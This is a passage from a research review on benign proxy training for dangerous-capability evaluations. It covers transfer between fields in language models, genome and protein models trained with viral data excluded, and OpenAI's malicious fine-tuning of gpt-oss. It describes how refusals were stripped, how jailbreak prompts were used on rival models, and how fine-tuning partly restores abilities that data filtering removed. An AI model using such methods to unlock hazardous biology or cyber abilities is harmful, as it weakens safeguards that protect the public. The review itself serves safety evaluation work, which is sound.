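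Huan and colleagues also propose a Transferability Index, which divides the average percentage improvement outside mathematics by the average percentage improvement in mathematics. The index is a poor guide here, partly because the planning score started so low that it accounts for about 87 per cent of the reinforcement-learning copy's percentage improvement on reasoning tests outside mathematics. The highest index, 742 against 80 for the reinforcement-learning copy, went to a third copy that had learned very little mathematics, which made the denominator tiny. Gains in test points are more reliable, and evaluators should report both gains as well as their ratio.

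#### Starting from a model that already reasons

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Breaking Barriers*. They compared 18 released models with the versions their developers had started from. On average, reinforcement learning had raised scores by 2.9 points in the fields it covered and lowered them by 3.2 points elsewhere. The changes outside the training fields varied widely, from a loss of 28 points to a gain of 24, and the developers had used different data and methods.

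In its own experiment, the team trained three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, each on 40,000 problems from one field, either mathematics, programming, or subjects that depend on knowledge, such as law and finance. Overall, no copy improved significantly outside its own field. The mathematics copy gained 3.1 points on mathematics and lost 1.8 on the rest.

The difference from the other experiments is most likely due to the starting model. Hu and colleagues used one that had already learned to reason at length from a much stronger model's solutions, while Yang and colleagues and the other teams used base models. A model may benefit only once from learning to work through a problem and present an answer, and it can learn this from nearly any field. When Hu and colleagues repeated the mathematics training on a Llama model without that preparation, its score in other fields rose by 1.4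 points, a small but statistically significant gain.

Evaluators fine-tune finished models that already reason at length, so they should probably expect less transfer from a distant proxy than the results on base models suggest. However, results from a model with 1.5 billion parameters are weak evidence about models hundreds of times larger.

### Science models outside their training tasks

A model's score in the field where it trained is a poor predictor of its score elsewhere. *Learning Transferable Reaction Mechanisms from Visual Chemical Knowledge* (2026) tested models that predict the steps of ordinary chemical reactions. It reports that its own model beat the best rival by only 0.9 points on the dataset used for training, but by 12.5 points on a different set of reactions. An evaluator who used the training dataset as a proxy would have judged the two models about equally good.

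Judging research is a convenient test of transfer because the task can stay the same while the field changes. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) fine-tuned models on management research and had them sort work in seven other social sciences into four tiers. The best model, GPT-4.1, averaged 37.9 per cent in those seven fields, compared with 55.0 per cent in management. If the tiers are equal in size, guessing would score 25 per cent, so the model kept about 43 per cent of its advantage over guessing.

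*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) tested transfer to a more distant field, biology. Two models trained on papers from computer science, mathematics, physics and other fields had to pick the more cited of two biology preprints. Training raised their accuracy by 3.1 and 5.6 percentage points, or about five and nine more correct answers on the 160 test pairs. These gains are too small to be confident that anything transferred.

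Practising in one field sometimes improves performance in a neighbouring field but not in the practised one. *RecurSciBench* (2026) tested AI agent systems that improve through experience, not necessarily by fine-tuning. After one system practised on chemistry tasks, its physics score rose from 0.505 to 0.541 while its chemistry score stayed at 0.50. A transfer ratio would be meaningless here because the chemistry gain, its denominator, is roughly zero. Another system got worse overall whichever of the four sciences it practised on.

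In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) found that for hazardous chemistry, harmless data from the nearest subfield gave about two thirds of the gain from hazardous data, and that data from more distant fields mostly gave much less.

### What carries over and what does not

The ability to give an answer in the expected form transfers most easily. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, the model initially scored 8 to 11 per cent on the science test, where guessing among four options should score 25 per cent. It must often have failed to produce an answer that the scoring program could read. Mathematics training raised its score to 19.6 per cent and logic training to 21.5 per cent. Both scores are still below the level expected from guessing, so the model may have gained no ability in science.

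Puzzle training took the model to 29.2 per cent and science training to 36.9. If only the points above 25 count, the ratio for puzzles falls from 0.68 to 0.35. The correction is crude, but it shows how much of an apparently good transfer result can come from format. (The science training problems were all multiple-choice, like the test, so part of the gain from science training may also be practice with the format.)

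*REASONING GYM* (2025), which trains models on automatically generated problems, likewise attributes an early jump in reward to models learning the answer format. It also reports that training on games improved performance in algebra by 21.8 per cent, although the models remained poor at the games. Format can also hide ability, as in *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), where training on programming made a base model's output so rigid that the scorer could not always find its answers to other kinds of question.

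Longer and more careful reasoning also seems to carry over to other fields. Huan and colleagues found that the words that became more likely after reinforcement learning on mathematics were often connecting words such as "But" and "So", which a model uses when it checks a step or changes direction. Supervised training on mathematics also changed the likelihood of many words unrelated to the task.

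The training topic may hardly matter for this kind of gain. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on ordinary chat requests, with another model scoring the replies, improved mathematics and programming nearly as much as training on mathematics did, but that training with a simple answer checker gave limited gains on open-ended requests. A proxy with checkable answers may therefore be a poor way to bring out skill at a dangerous task that requires long, open-ended advice.

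Tool use is harder to classify. *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools* (2025) tested a model on chemistry questions after it had learned to use software on mathematics problems. The most suitable chemistry library had never appeared in the fine-tuning data or the prompts, so the model had to recognise that it needed a different tool. This is a good test of whether the habit of using tools transfers, but not of whether the model can learn an unfamiliar tool, since the library may well have been described in its original training data.

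Facts transfer much less. Of the released models Hu and colleagues examined, those trained on mathematics, programming or both gained 11.1 points on mathematics and 5.8 on programming, but lost 0.3 on medicine, law, finance and fact-checking. In Huan and colleagues' experiment, reinforcement learning on mathematics added 15.1 points in graduate-level science but only 2.6 on medical questions. Mathematics problems contain almost no medical facts, so any improvement on medical questions has to come from better use of facts the model had already learned.

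Even the facts of one profession may be of little use in another, because "knowledge-intensive" fields don't have much knowledge in common, though they look alike in a table of results. In the study by Hu and colleagues, training a model on finance lowered its score from 64 to 48 per cent on a test of checking statements against tables, and the model also did worse on medicine and law.

Procedures specific to a field fall somewhere in between. The logic problems needed no outside facts, yet training on the best neighbouring field gave only 17 per cent of the gain from training on the logic problems themselves. In chemistry, developers disagree about how much groundwork a model needs. *Chem-R* (2025) says that current language models lack core chemical knowledge, and it trains its model on that knowledge first. *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* (2025) skipped that stage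 and trained a general model with 24 billion parameters on 640,730 problems from 375 chemistry tasks. The two positions may be close, since that many problems can teach a model a good deal of chemistry.

### Topic, task type or reasoning

Benign proxy data can resemble the dangerous task in topic, task type, or the reasoning required. Evaluators usually describe proxies by topic ("harmless biology"), but the most direct test suggests that shared reasoning is a better guide to transfer.

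Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic*, built four sets of 500 mathematics problems, two about probability and two about combinatorics, the mathematics of counting arrangements. Within each topic, one set required finding a quantity that stays the same as other things change, and the other required counting the same collection in two ways. They fine-tuned five models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on 450 worked solutions from one set and scored them on the others.

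Solutions with the same method and a different topic helped more than solutions with the same topic and a different method in all 20 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. In a second experiment, which covered number theory and geometry and used two other methods, the average difference was 14.3 points. In the first experiment, four of the five models improved with both kinds of data, gaining an average of 11 to 17 points from same-method solutions and 2 to 7 from same-topic solutions. The fifth, a Qwen model, gained 9.9 points from same-method solutions and lost 6.3 from same-topic solutions.

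Selecting data by common measures of text similarity would have led to the wrong choice in the second experiment. On a measure that compares numerical representations of meaning, problems on the same topic had a similarity of 0.73 to their closest match in the target set, and those with the same method only 0.54. A count of distinctive shared words also favoured the problems on the same topic. An evaluator who chose a proxy because its text resembled hazardous text could make the same mistake.

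Topic may still matter, for two reasons. An AI model wrote the problems, and Goudarzi and colleagues kept only those whose solution method three other models agreed on, so the categories are unusually clear-cut. More importantly, all the models tested presumably knew basic probability and geometry already. Practice with the right method can't teach a model the facts of a field it doesn't know. This would explain why text from the right field helped RoBERTa and science training worked best for the science test.

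Evidence from models that handle images supports the same conclusion. *WOVEN* (2026) trained on many small sets of examples and compared which test results each set improved. Sets that taught the same kind of reasoning tended to improve the same results, with an average correlation of 0.32. For sets that showed the same type of action but taught different reasoning, the correlation was −0.22, about the same as for sets with neither in common.

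The evidence on task type is weaker. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) fine-tuned three models on every combination of three subjects (medicine, sport and finance) and four tasks (advice, summaries, tutoring and critique). The effects spread mainly to the same task in other subjects. But the study measured how often the models behaved badly after training, and bad behaviour may not spread in the same way as a skill.

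*ArgBench* (2026) measured the effect of shared skills on five argument-analysis tasks. Training on other tasks that used the same skill gave the best result on three of the five. On one of those three, spotting personal attacks, training on a different skill scored only 0.001 lower. On the remaining two tasks, training on a different skill worked better.

Similar reasoning is probably the best single predictor of transfer when a model already knows the subject, and topic becomes important when it doesn't. Vocabulary overlap, which Gururangan and colleagues used to choose their irrelevant fields, is still an easy way to find a subject that a model has barely read about. But the overlap between two fields is the same whichever comes first, so it can't predict differences between the two directions of transfer, which were large for logic and mathematics. To measure those differences, evaluators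 have to train on each field and test on the other.

The safest proxy would match the hazardous data in both topic and reasoning. Where that is impossible, evaluators could train one copy of the model on data with the same topic and another on data that requires the same kind of reasoning. If only the second copy improves, the model probably already knew the relevant facts and needed practice in using them.

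### Confounds

Changes in answer length and style can be mistaken for transfer. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, answers became longer during training on mathematics and science but shorter during training on programming, logic and tables. If the scorer favours detail, a proxy that teaches a model to write long answers will seem to teach it the subject. A control copy of the model should therefore be trained on examples from an unrelated field that match the proxy data in length and style. Cheng and colleagues tried to rule out a related problem, that models were merely learning to follow instructions, by training until scores levelled off and repeating the experiment with a larger model.

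Overlap between training and test data is hard to eliminate. Public mathematics datasets often reuse the same competition problems. Cheng and colleagues found that similarity tools wrongly flagged different problems as duplicates when they shared a template, so they removed a question only if its full text appeared inside another. This rule still removed 27 per cent of their mathematics data, but it would have missed reworded copies.

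*MATRIX* (2026) trains and tests models on materials science. Its training and test sets come from different documents and share no text, figures or captions. This prevents copying, but a training document and a test document can still report the same fact.

*CrossTrace* (2026) credits reasoning learned from biomedical examples with helping a model generate computer-science hypotheses. But half of that model's training data was computer science, while the model it outperformed was trained on no records from the collection that supplied the test. The improvement could be due to the closer match between the training data and the test.

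The quality and difficulty of the data can matter as much as its topic. When Cheng and colleagues replaced a broad range of mathematics problems with harder mathematics problems, the model gained 5.9 points on a difficult mathematics competition, but its score on a basic programming test fell from 82.3 to 73.1. If two proxies differ in both subject and difficulty, comparing them can't show which difference caused the result.

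Goudarzi and colleagues used every problem set once as the same-topic source and once as the same-method source, so that a set with unusually good solutions would help both sides of the comparison equally. Evaluators could use the same design for harmless pairs of fields, with each field serving once as the proxy and once as the target.

The order of training also matters. A model that Yang and colleagues trained only on science scored 38.3 per cent on the science test. Further training on mathematics lowered its score to 25.4 per cent, about the level of guessing, whereas a model trained on mathematics first and science second scored 40.8 per cent. An evaluator who trains a model on several proxies in sequence could therefore erase much of what it learned from the first. Mixing the proxies is probably safer. A model trained on mathematics, science and logic together scored 40.0 per cent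 on science and beat the logic-only model on logic.

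## Transfer across biological distance in genome models

Biologists classify living things and viruses by grouping related species into a genus and related genera into a family. Researchers can therefore train a genome model on some groups, test it on another, and know in advance roughly how distant the two are. Training proxies for language models are hard to rank this way because there is no agreed scale for how far apart two subjects such as law and chemistry are.

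A genome model works much like a language model but is trained on DNA instead of text. It learns by predicting the next nucleotide, one of the four chemical units that make up DNA, in the genomes of many organisms. To predict well, it has to learn patterns left by evolution, such as which changes to a gene are common and which rarely survive. Biologists use these models to estimate whether a mutation is harmful and to design new sequences.

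### What Evo 2's developers left out

According to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025), Evo 2 learned from more than 9.3 trillion nucleotides from over 128,000 genomes. Its developers excluded viruses that infect humans, animals, plants and other complex organisms, but kept those that infect bacteria. They also published the training data and the model's parameters, so outsiders can see what is missing and test whether training on related data restores the model's ability to model the excluded viruses.

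Sequence databases record which organism each genome came from, so the exclusion is easier to define than filtering in language models, where O'Brien and colleagues had to pick out documents by their vocabulary. Evo 2 also was not trained to refuse requests, so the unmodified model can serve as the refusal-free baseline.

The commentary *The time window before biological AI spreads* reports that the exclusion weakened Evo 2's predictions of human virus sequences and its performance on related tasks. There is no otherwise identical Evo 2 trained with the missing viruses, so researchers can measure how much fine-tuning improves the model, but not what share of the lost ability it restores.

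### Species, genus and family

*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) introduced BioRiskEval, a set of tests covering viral sequence prediction, mutation effects, and virulence. The paper applied these tests to the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2.

For the sequence tests, they fine-tuned the model on relatives of a held-out group of viruses and then measured its perplexity on that group. Perplexity, another way of expressing loss, is roughly the number of letters the model is choosing between at each position. Guessing evenly among four letters gives a perplexity of 4, and lower is better. They used harmless DNA from Evo 2's original training data as a reference level.

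| Held-out group | Fine-tuning data | Perplexity on the held-out group |
|---|---|---|
| One species, tested in two genera | Other species in the same genus | Soon fell to the level of familiar DNA in both cases |
| One genus in the first family | Other genera in that family | Fell by about 20 per cent, but stayed above the familiar level |
| One genus in the second family | Other genera in that family | No significant fall |

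In two of these tests, which involve the same genus, biological closeness clearly mattered more than the number of sequences. When the team held out one species, sequences from the other species in the genus were enough to bring the model to the familiar level. When the team held out the whole genus, about three times as many sequences from the rest of the family made no significant difference.

Wei and colleagues don't find the success with species surprising, since species in one genus usually have similar genomes. But the result means that restricting data on one species would achieve little if data on its close relatives stayed public.

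The results are less informative about harmless proxies, because all the fine-tuning data came from the kinds of virus that Evo 2's developers had excluded. The experiment therefore measured distance within the hazardous data, whereas an evaluator who used only harmless sequences would usually start further from that data. A transfer ratio also can't be calculated, because no copy of the model was trained on the held-out group itself. With only two families, the experiment can't show whether the genus results differ because of biology or because the second family supplied less than half as much training data.

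Taxonomic distance is still a useful measure because experts set it without reference to the model. It also seems to match something in how models represent viruses. *ViroBench* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 66 DNA and RNA models on viral tasks. It also examined one model's mistakes in sorting viruses into families and found that they clustered among neighbouring groups.

But the ranks are not evenly spaced, and a shared rank does not guarantee equal similarity. They also don't reflect when a virus was discovered. Nearly all the models that Ye and colleagues tested did worse on recently discovered viruses than on viruses from held-out genera. One model's F1 score for predicting a virus's host was 81 out of 100 on the held-out genera and 47 on the recent discoveries. The two test sets contained different viruses, so novelty may not explain the whole difference, but an evaluator concerned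 about new viruses shouldn't rely on taxonomic distance alone.

### Harmless viruses as a proxy

In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two copies of the same version of Evo 2, one on viruses that infect bacteria, as a harmless control, and the other on viruses that infect humans. They then tested both copies on 12 genomes of human-infecting viruses that neither had trained on.

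The second test was to identify mutations that change a particular trait of a virus absent from all the training data. The score runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect discrimination.

| Version of Evo 2 | Median perplexity on unseen human viruses | Trait prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 3.83 | No better than guessing |
| After harmless viruses | 3.73 | No better than guessing |
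| After human-infecting viruses | 3.55 | 0.59 |

The transfer ratio is 0.10/0.28, or about 0.36, for perplexity and about zero for trait prediction. The proxy, model and hazardous data are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the test.

Neither figure is precise. With only 12 test genomes, the difference in perplexity between the two fine-tuned copies was not statistically significant, so the data don't rule out that harmless viruses worked about as well as human ones. The small gain in the copy trained on harmless viruses may also have nothing to do with viruses. To save computing power, the team shortened the stretch of DNA that the model processes at once, and they suspect that this damaged the model. Further training on any data might have repaired some of the damage. If the whole gain of 0.10 was repair, the model learned nothing useful about human viruses from the harmless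 ones, and the ratio is zero on both tests.

Fine-tuning on hazardous data also did little to improve the model's performance on unseen viruses. Median perplexity fell from 3.84 to 2.16 on the genomes used for training, but only to 3.55 on unseen genomes, so the model had mostly learned the specific genomes it was trained on. A specialised tool scored 0.8 on trait prediction, well above the fine-tuned model.

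Righetti, Lukosiute and Black later repeated the hazardous half of the experiment in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*. Perplexity on unseen viruses fell from 3.60 to 3.09, a larger drop than in the original, but still not statistically significant. The repeat shares an author with the first study and had no harmless control, so it adds little evidence about proxies. The paper also reports that Evo 2's developers have publicly acknowledged that fine-tuning can partly restore the excluded abilities. Righetti and colleagues think the misuse risk from a fine-tuned Evo 2 is probably low, because other public models already do better on some of the relevant tasks.

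### When the measures disagree

Wei and colleagues also found that the choice of test could change the conclusion. They estimated the effects of mutations in two ways. First, they compared the probabilities that Evo 2 gave to the mutated sequences with laboratory measurements. Second, they used a linear probe, a simple formula that takes the model's internal values as input and is fitted to a small set of labelled examples. They used another probe to predict virulence in mice.

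Wei and colleagues fitted the same kind of probe to Llama, an ordinary language model, to see how much a probe could find in a model with no training in genetics. The scores below are correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The Llama scores are calculated from the percentage differences the paper reports.

| Measure | Evo 2 before fine-tuning | Evo 2 after fine-tuning on excluded kinds of virus | Llama |
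|---|---|---|---|
| Mutation effects, from the model's probabilities | 0.03 | 0.16 | Not tested |
| Mutation effects, from a probe | 0.16 | Almost unchanged | 0.10 |
| Virulence, from a probe | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.26 |

Fine-tuning on viruses sharply improved sequence prediction (first row) but hardly changed virulence prediction (second row). The second row suggests that the model had useful signal from the start, though its ordinary output didn't show it. From the first row alone, an evaluator would conclude that the exclusion had removed the ability and that fine-tuning had restored it. Wei and colleagues conclude that perplexity may be a poor substitute for measuring what a model has learned about virulence.

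They also conclude that Evo 2 probably acquired harmful knowledge despite the exclusion, but the Llama scores suggest a weaker conclusion. Llama had no training on genomes, yet it reached about two thirds of Evo 2's probe score on mutations and more than half of its score on virulence, so much of the signal must come from the labelled examples and from simple features of the sequences. Evo 2's remaining advantage is real, but it may well reflect general biology that also applies to viruses.

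Some viral material may also have remained in supposedly virus-free training data. One model that Ye and colleagues classify as having no viral training data scored 70 out of 100 at sorting viruses from held-out genera into taxonomic groups, close to the 76 scored by the best model trained on viruses. They suggest that it learned from remnants of ancient viruses embedded in the genomes of other organisms.

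An evaluator choosing a test proxy should run a probe on the model before any fine-tuning. If the probe already detects the signal, a small gain after proxy training is not reassuring, because there was little left to gain. The transfer ratio is also of little use in that case, since even hazardous training added only about 0.02 on virulence.

It also makes sense to choose a test close to the feared use and to treat perplexity as supporting evidence. Ye and colleagues found models that predicted viral sequences fairly well but wrote protein-coding sequences with an unnatural composition. When they compared 1,143 generated proteins with their natural counterparts, only 22 had a broadly similar predicted structure. Black and colleagues raise the opposite concern, that a model with poor average perplexity might occasionally produce something dangerous. Average perplexity may therefore understate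 the risk, because someone who wants to cause harm can tolerate many failures.

Wei and colleagues tested only one model, had virulence data for a single kind of virus, and did not test other harmful abilities, such as designing viral proteins. They describe the correlations for mutation effects as modest and say that the model's current abilities are not readily exploitable. Their mutation scores don't account for the direction of a correlation, so a model that ranked mutations exactly backwards would get a perfect score.

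### Protein models with an unfiltered twin

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained protein models with and without viral proteins in their training data, a comparison that Evo 2 lacks. The models came in several sizes, the largest with 3 billion parameters. Proteins are chains of amino acids that genes encode, and these models learn by filling in hidden parts of the chains.

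When the team left only some viral families out of the training data, the models' performance dropped mainly on those families, even though the data still included other viruses. This fits the weak transfer between genera in BioRiskEval and supports Bloomfield and colleagues' assumption that a model needs closely related data to acquire a capability.

Making the models larger didn't close the gap. From the smallest size to the largest, the unfiltered model got better at predicting the effects of mutations on both viral and non-viral proteins. The filtered model gained almost exactly as much on non-viral proteins, but only 36 per cent as much on viral ones. Fine-tuning on the excluded sequences restored nearly all the lost performance at every size.

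Maiwald and colleagues also fine-tuned one copy of the largest filtered model on harmless laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins, and another on a mixture of viral and non-viral measurements. On viral proteins, the harmless data closed 63 per cent of the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models, and the mixture closed 82 per cent. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a transfer ratio of about 0.77. On a separate set of viral measurements, unrelated to the fine-tuning data, the figures were 33 and 51 per cent, a ratio of about 0.65.

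These ratios are much higher than those from Evo 2, probably because the harmless data trained the model on the same task as the test, with only the proteins changed. The unfiltered model also benefited from this training. Giving both models the harmless data therefore reduced the filtered model's disadvantage by only about a fifth, while the mixture reduced it by nearly half. Harmless data made the filtered model considerably better at the task but replaced little of what the missing viruses would have taught it. An evaluator asking how capable the model could become needs to measure its improvement, while one asking whether the exclusion still has an effect needs to measure the remaining gap between the models.

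Transfer also varied with what the model had to predict. In the larger models, filtering harmed predictions of viral protein stability less than predictions of how well the virus functions, probably because stability depends on physics common to all proteins.

The averages hide a lot of variation. One viral family accounted for about three quarters of the loss in sequence prediction, and the unfiltered models had predicted that family best. For most of the others, the models had less ability to lose. Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once and used a design that does relatively poorly on viral proteins. They add that no benchmark yet translates such scores into biological risk.

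### From sequences to language models

The percentages in these experiments shouldn't be applied to language models. A genome model needs example sequences, whereas a language model can also reason from an explanation in its prompt, as O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did. Language models might therefore transfer across a biological distance that Evo 2 could not.

But the easy transfer between species could also make a textbook look like a better substitute for hazardous documents than it is. Related viruses share much of their genomes because they have a common ancestor, while facts in text are often unrelated to each other, like Deeb and Roger's invented birthdays.

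The two kinds of model could also contribute to harm in different ways. Righetti and colleagues describe the traditional view that language models make existing knowledge more accessible to novices, while biological models let experts design things they otherwise couldn't. They argue that this division is breaking down as AI agents learn to operate and modify biological models. Even so, a gain in sequence prediction doesn't measure how much a chatbot's advice has improved, so a safety argument about one kind of model shouldn't be based on results from the other.

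The experimental design should carry over better to language models. Researchers could train one model without material on a harmless technique, another without the technique's subfield, and a third without the whole field, plus an otherwise identical model on unfiltered data for comparison. Fine-tuning each model on the nearest remaining material would show how quickly transfer falls with distance. The researchers would have to decide what counts as near, and Goudarzi and colleagues' results suggest grouping material by reasoning as well as by topic.

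## The gpt-oss tests: a release decision based on proxy training

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight language models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Before the release, OpenAI researchers fine-tuned a near-final version of the larger model to make it as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues call this malicious fine-tuning.

OpenAI tested whether an attacker could bring the model up to the High level of its Preparedness Framework. In biology, a High model gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach High in either field, even after this training. This is an inability argument, and most of the fine-tuning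 data behind it was harmless.

### The assumed attacker

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch, but could train it much further and collect data from the dangerous field.

The experiment did not match that last assumption, because OpenAI mostly trained the model on proxies. It did give its stand-in attacker better methods than most real attackers would have, including the reinforcement-learning system it uses for its own reasoning models. If the assumed attacker is realistic, the missing data is therefore the main reason to doubt the result.

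The model had already been through extensive reinforcement learning, so the team expected improvements in specific risky areas but no large general improvement. They reported scores for both a refusal-free baseline and the fully fine-tuned models, so readers can separate most of the effects.

### What the biology model trained on

In their abstract, Wallace and colleagues write that they curated tasks "related to threat creation". The sources they list are mostly much tamer.

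| Training source | Kind of training proxy |
|---|---|
| Biology questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions | General material from the same field |
| Two public question sets on cloning and laboratory protocols | General material from the same field |
| OpenAI's internal biology translation set | Probably general material |
| Biology and chemistry questions from WMDP | Sanitized material |
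| Internal multiple-choice questions on organic chemistry | Neighbouring field |
| Laboratory protocols with planted errors | Synthetic tasks |
| Internal "tacit knowledge brainstorming" set, made with Gryphon Scientific | Unclear, possibly close to hazardous data |
| Browsing tasks from Deep Research, OpenAI's web-research tool | None of the four; practice with a tool |
| Unsafe requests that the model learns to accept | None of the four; removes refusals |

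The Gryphon set is the most likely to fit the abstract's description. Tacit knowledge is practical know-how that people seldom write down. OpenAI chose Gryphon as a partner for its experience with dangerous biological agents in national security work. If the set covered real obstacles to making a weapon, the experiment included some hazardous data, and its conclusion is stronger than the rest of the list suggests. Wallace and colleagues don't give sizes or shares for the biology sources, so outsiders can't tell how much the set mattered.

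### Which cell the tests measured

The team ran four main biology tests.

- Tacit Knowledge asks multiple-choice questions about practical points that are obscure to people outside the field, at each stage of making a biological weapon.
- Gryphon Free Response asks for long written answers about the same stages.
- ProtocolQA describes an ordinary published laboratory protocol with an error in it and the result of following it, and asks how to fix the procedure.
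- TroubleshootingBench is similar but uses 52 protocols that scientists had carried out themselves and that are not available online.

ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench are benign proxies and clearly belong in the upper left cell of the two-by-two table (harmless training, harmless test). The two Gryphon tests are closer to the target task because they cover weapons directly, but they score only what a model writes or chooses. Nobody measured whether a person could do the dangerous work with the model's help. The bottom row, training on hazardous data, is empty unless the Gryphon training set contained such data.

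### Biology results

The scores below are percentages, as Wallace and colleagues charted them. The last row gives the bar OpenAI set from tests of human experts.

| Model | Tacit Knowledge | Gryphon Free Response | ProtocolQA | Troubleshooting-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss before fine-tuning | 68.0 | 0.0 | 26.5 | 23.0 |
| Refusal-free baseline | 67.0 | 62.5 | 22.5 | 23.7 |
| Baseline plus browsing | 75.4 | 66.9 | 25.6 | 24.6 |
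| Baseline plus browsing and biology data | 75.7 | 71.5 | 28.2 | 25.7 |
| OpenAI o3, refusal-free, with browsing | 76.9 | 72.0 | 39.2 | 32.2 |
| Best rival open-weight model | 74.6 | 76.8 | 23.8 | 18.4 |
| Experts | 80 | 20 | 54 | 36.4 |

Removing refusals accounted for 62.5 of the 71.5 points gained on Gryphon Free Response. On the other three tests, it made little difference or lowered the score. Browsing added an average of 4.2 points across the four tests, and half of that came from Tacit Knowledge. The biology data added only another 2.2 points on average.

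Some of these differences are too small to interpret. ProtocolQA has 108 questions, so the 2.6-point difference from biology data amounts to about three questions, and Wallace and colleagues say that some of their tests have confidence intervals several points wide. The biology data may have taught the model a little or nothing.

The browsing result matters for the choice of proxy because a model that can search the web can read published papers during the test, which makes up for part of what the training proxies left out. Such a model may need less training on public material, just as O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did well when the prompt contained the relevant abstract. Browsing doesn't supply unpublished know-how, however, and questions about ordinary protocols would probably not lead the model to search for hazardous papers.

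Gryphon Free Response, the test most similar to a request for help with an attack, no longer separated the models. The refusal-free baseline scored three times the expert figure before any biology training, and so did the rival open models. These results gave little support to the claim that gpt-oss lacked the ability, so that claim had to rest on the two troubleshooting tests, where even the fully trained model scored well below the experts.

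It also scored below o3, an OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below High in biology. (In the paper's text, the fine-tuned model leads o3 by one point on Tacit Knowledge, but in the chart o3 leads by 1.2 points.) SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biotechnology risks, ran four further tests with OpenAI. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek R1 with browsing.

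### The comparison with other open models

OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would advance what people could already do with open-weight models. It compared the model with DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and found that on most tests at least one of them scored close to the fine-tuned gpt-oss. OpenAI concluded that the release was unlikely to significantly advance the state of the art in biology.

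The comparison was uneven because OpenAI did not fine-tune the rivals and, on its main tests, did not give them a browser. OpenAI's *gpt oss*, the web version of the model card, adds that on the long-form weapons questions the team got past the rivals' refusals with jailbreak prompts, which are worded to trick a model into answering. Overall, the comparison probably understates what an attacker could get from the rivals, which strengthens OpenAI's conclusion. The exception is TroubleshootingBench, where gpt-oss was significantly better than all three rivals both before and after fine-tuning.

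This second conclusion depends less on the training proxy than the first does. If hazardous data would have raised every model's score by about the same amount, leaving it out would make all the models look less dangerous without changing which one is ahead. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a series of open releases could each add little and still bring the whole group to a High or Critical level.

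### Half the biology text

OpenAI had tried to limit gpt-oss's dangerous knowledge during its original training. It reused filters from its earlier model GPT-4o to remove hazardous biosecurity material from the training data, and it roughly halved the amount of text from several biology-related datasets.

To see whether the halving had mattered, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model that did about as well on general tests but had trained without it. They used the same data to remove o4-mini's refusals. They expected o4-mini to do better at biology, but the two models performed similarly.

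The team concluded that the reduction had brought no easy safety gains. They also suggested that attackers might get no quick gains from continuing to pretrain gpt-oss on biology text. This second point substitutes for the experiment nobody ran, and it is rather weak. Half of a very large body of text probably still contains most of the facts in the whole, so doubling it again would add little. Hazardous data matters because it may contain facts that appear nowhere else in the training data. The two models may also have differed in other ways that hid an effect. Wallace and colleagues name only the halving as a difference in biology data, so the comparison may not test the hazard filter at all.

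In *Thoughts on CBRN/bio results for the new OpenAI open-weight model (GPT-oss-120b)*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote that it was unclear whether the filtering had any effect. He had hoped that removing virology text would greatly lower the model's virology scores, but it apparently did not. He guessed that the filter did very little but put the chance of a big effect at about 40 per cent.

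If the filter did fail, the proxy test becomes more believable, because the model had less left to learn from hazardous data.

### Cybersecurity

For the cyber model, the team used 264 capture-the-flag challenges at high-school, college and unclassified levels. The model worked in a terminal with standard security tools and could browse the web, except for pages that contained solutions. The team kept professional-level challenges for the final test. They also tested the model in five cyber ranges, which are small simulated networks where an attacker has to chain several steps.

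Training appeared to raise the score on professional challenges slightly, but the change was within the margin of error. OpenAI puts the fine-tuned model 3 percentage points below o3 on them. In the cyber ranges, every model scored zero without help. (The paper implies that hints produced some successes, while the model card says that no model solved a scenario even with hints. The model card used the release version of gpt-oss, which may explain the difference.)

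Removing refusals and letting the model browse helped most in biology but contributed almost nothing in the cyber tests. gpt-oss never refused in those tests. According to a classifier the team used, the model didn't try to browse in 74 per cent of cases, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4 per cent.

The team tried other ways of eliciting more.

- They trained the model on successful solutions from a precursor of o3, including a version that gpt-oss had reworded.
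- They had the model propose several possible next steps and choose the best.
- They let it attempt each challenge many times, and estimated that it would need 367 attempts to solve three quarters of the professional ones.

No method added more than 4 points, and none would have brought gpt-oss up to o3's level. Wallace and colleagues think that a well-resourced attacker could make hundreds of attempts when searching open-source code for flaws, but that needing so many attempts would deter someone trying to stay hidden on a live system.

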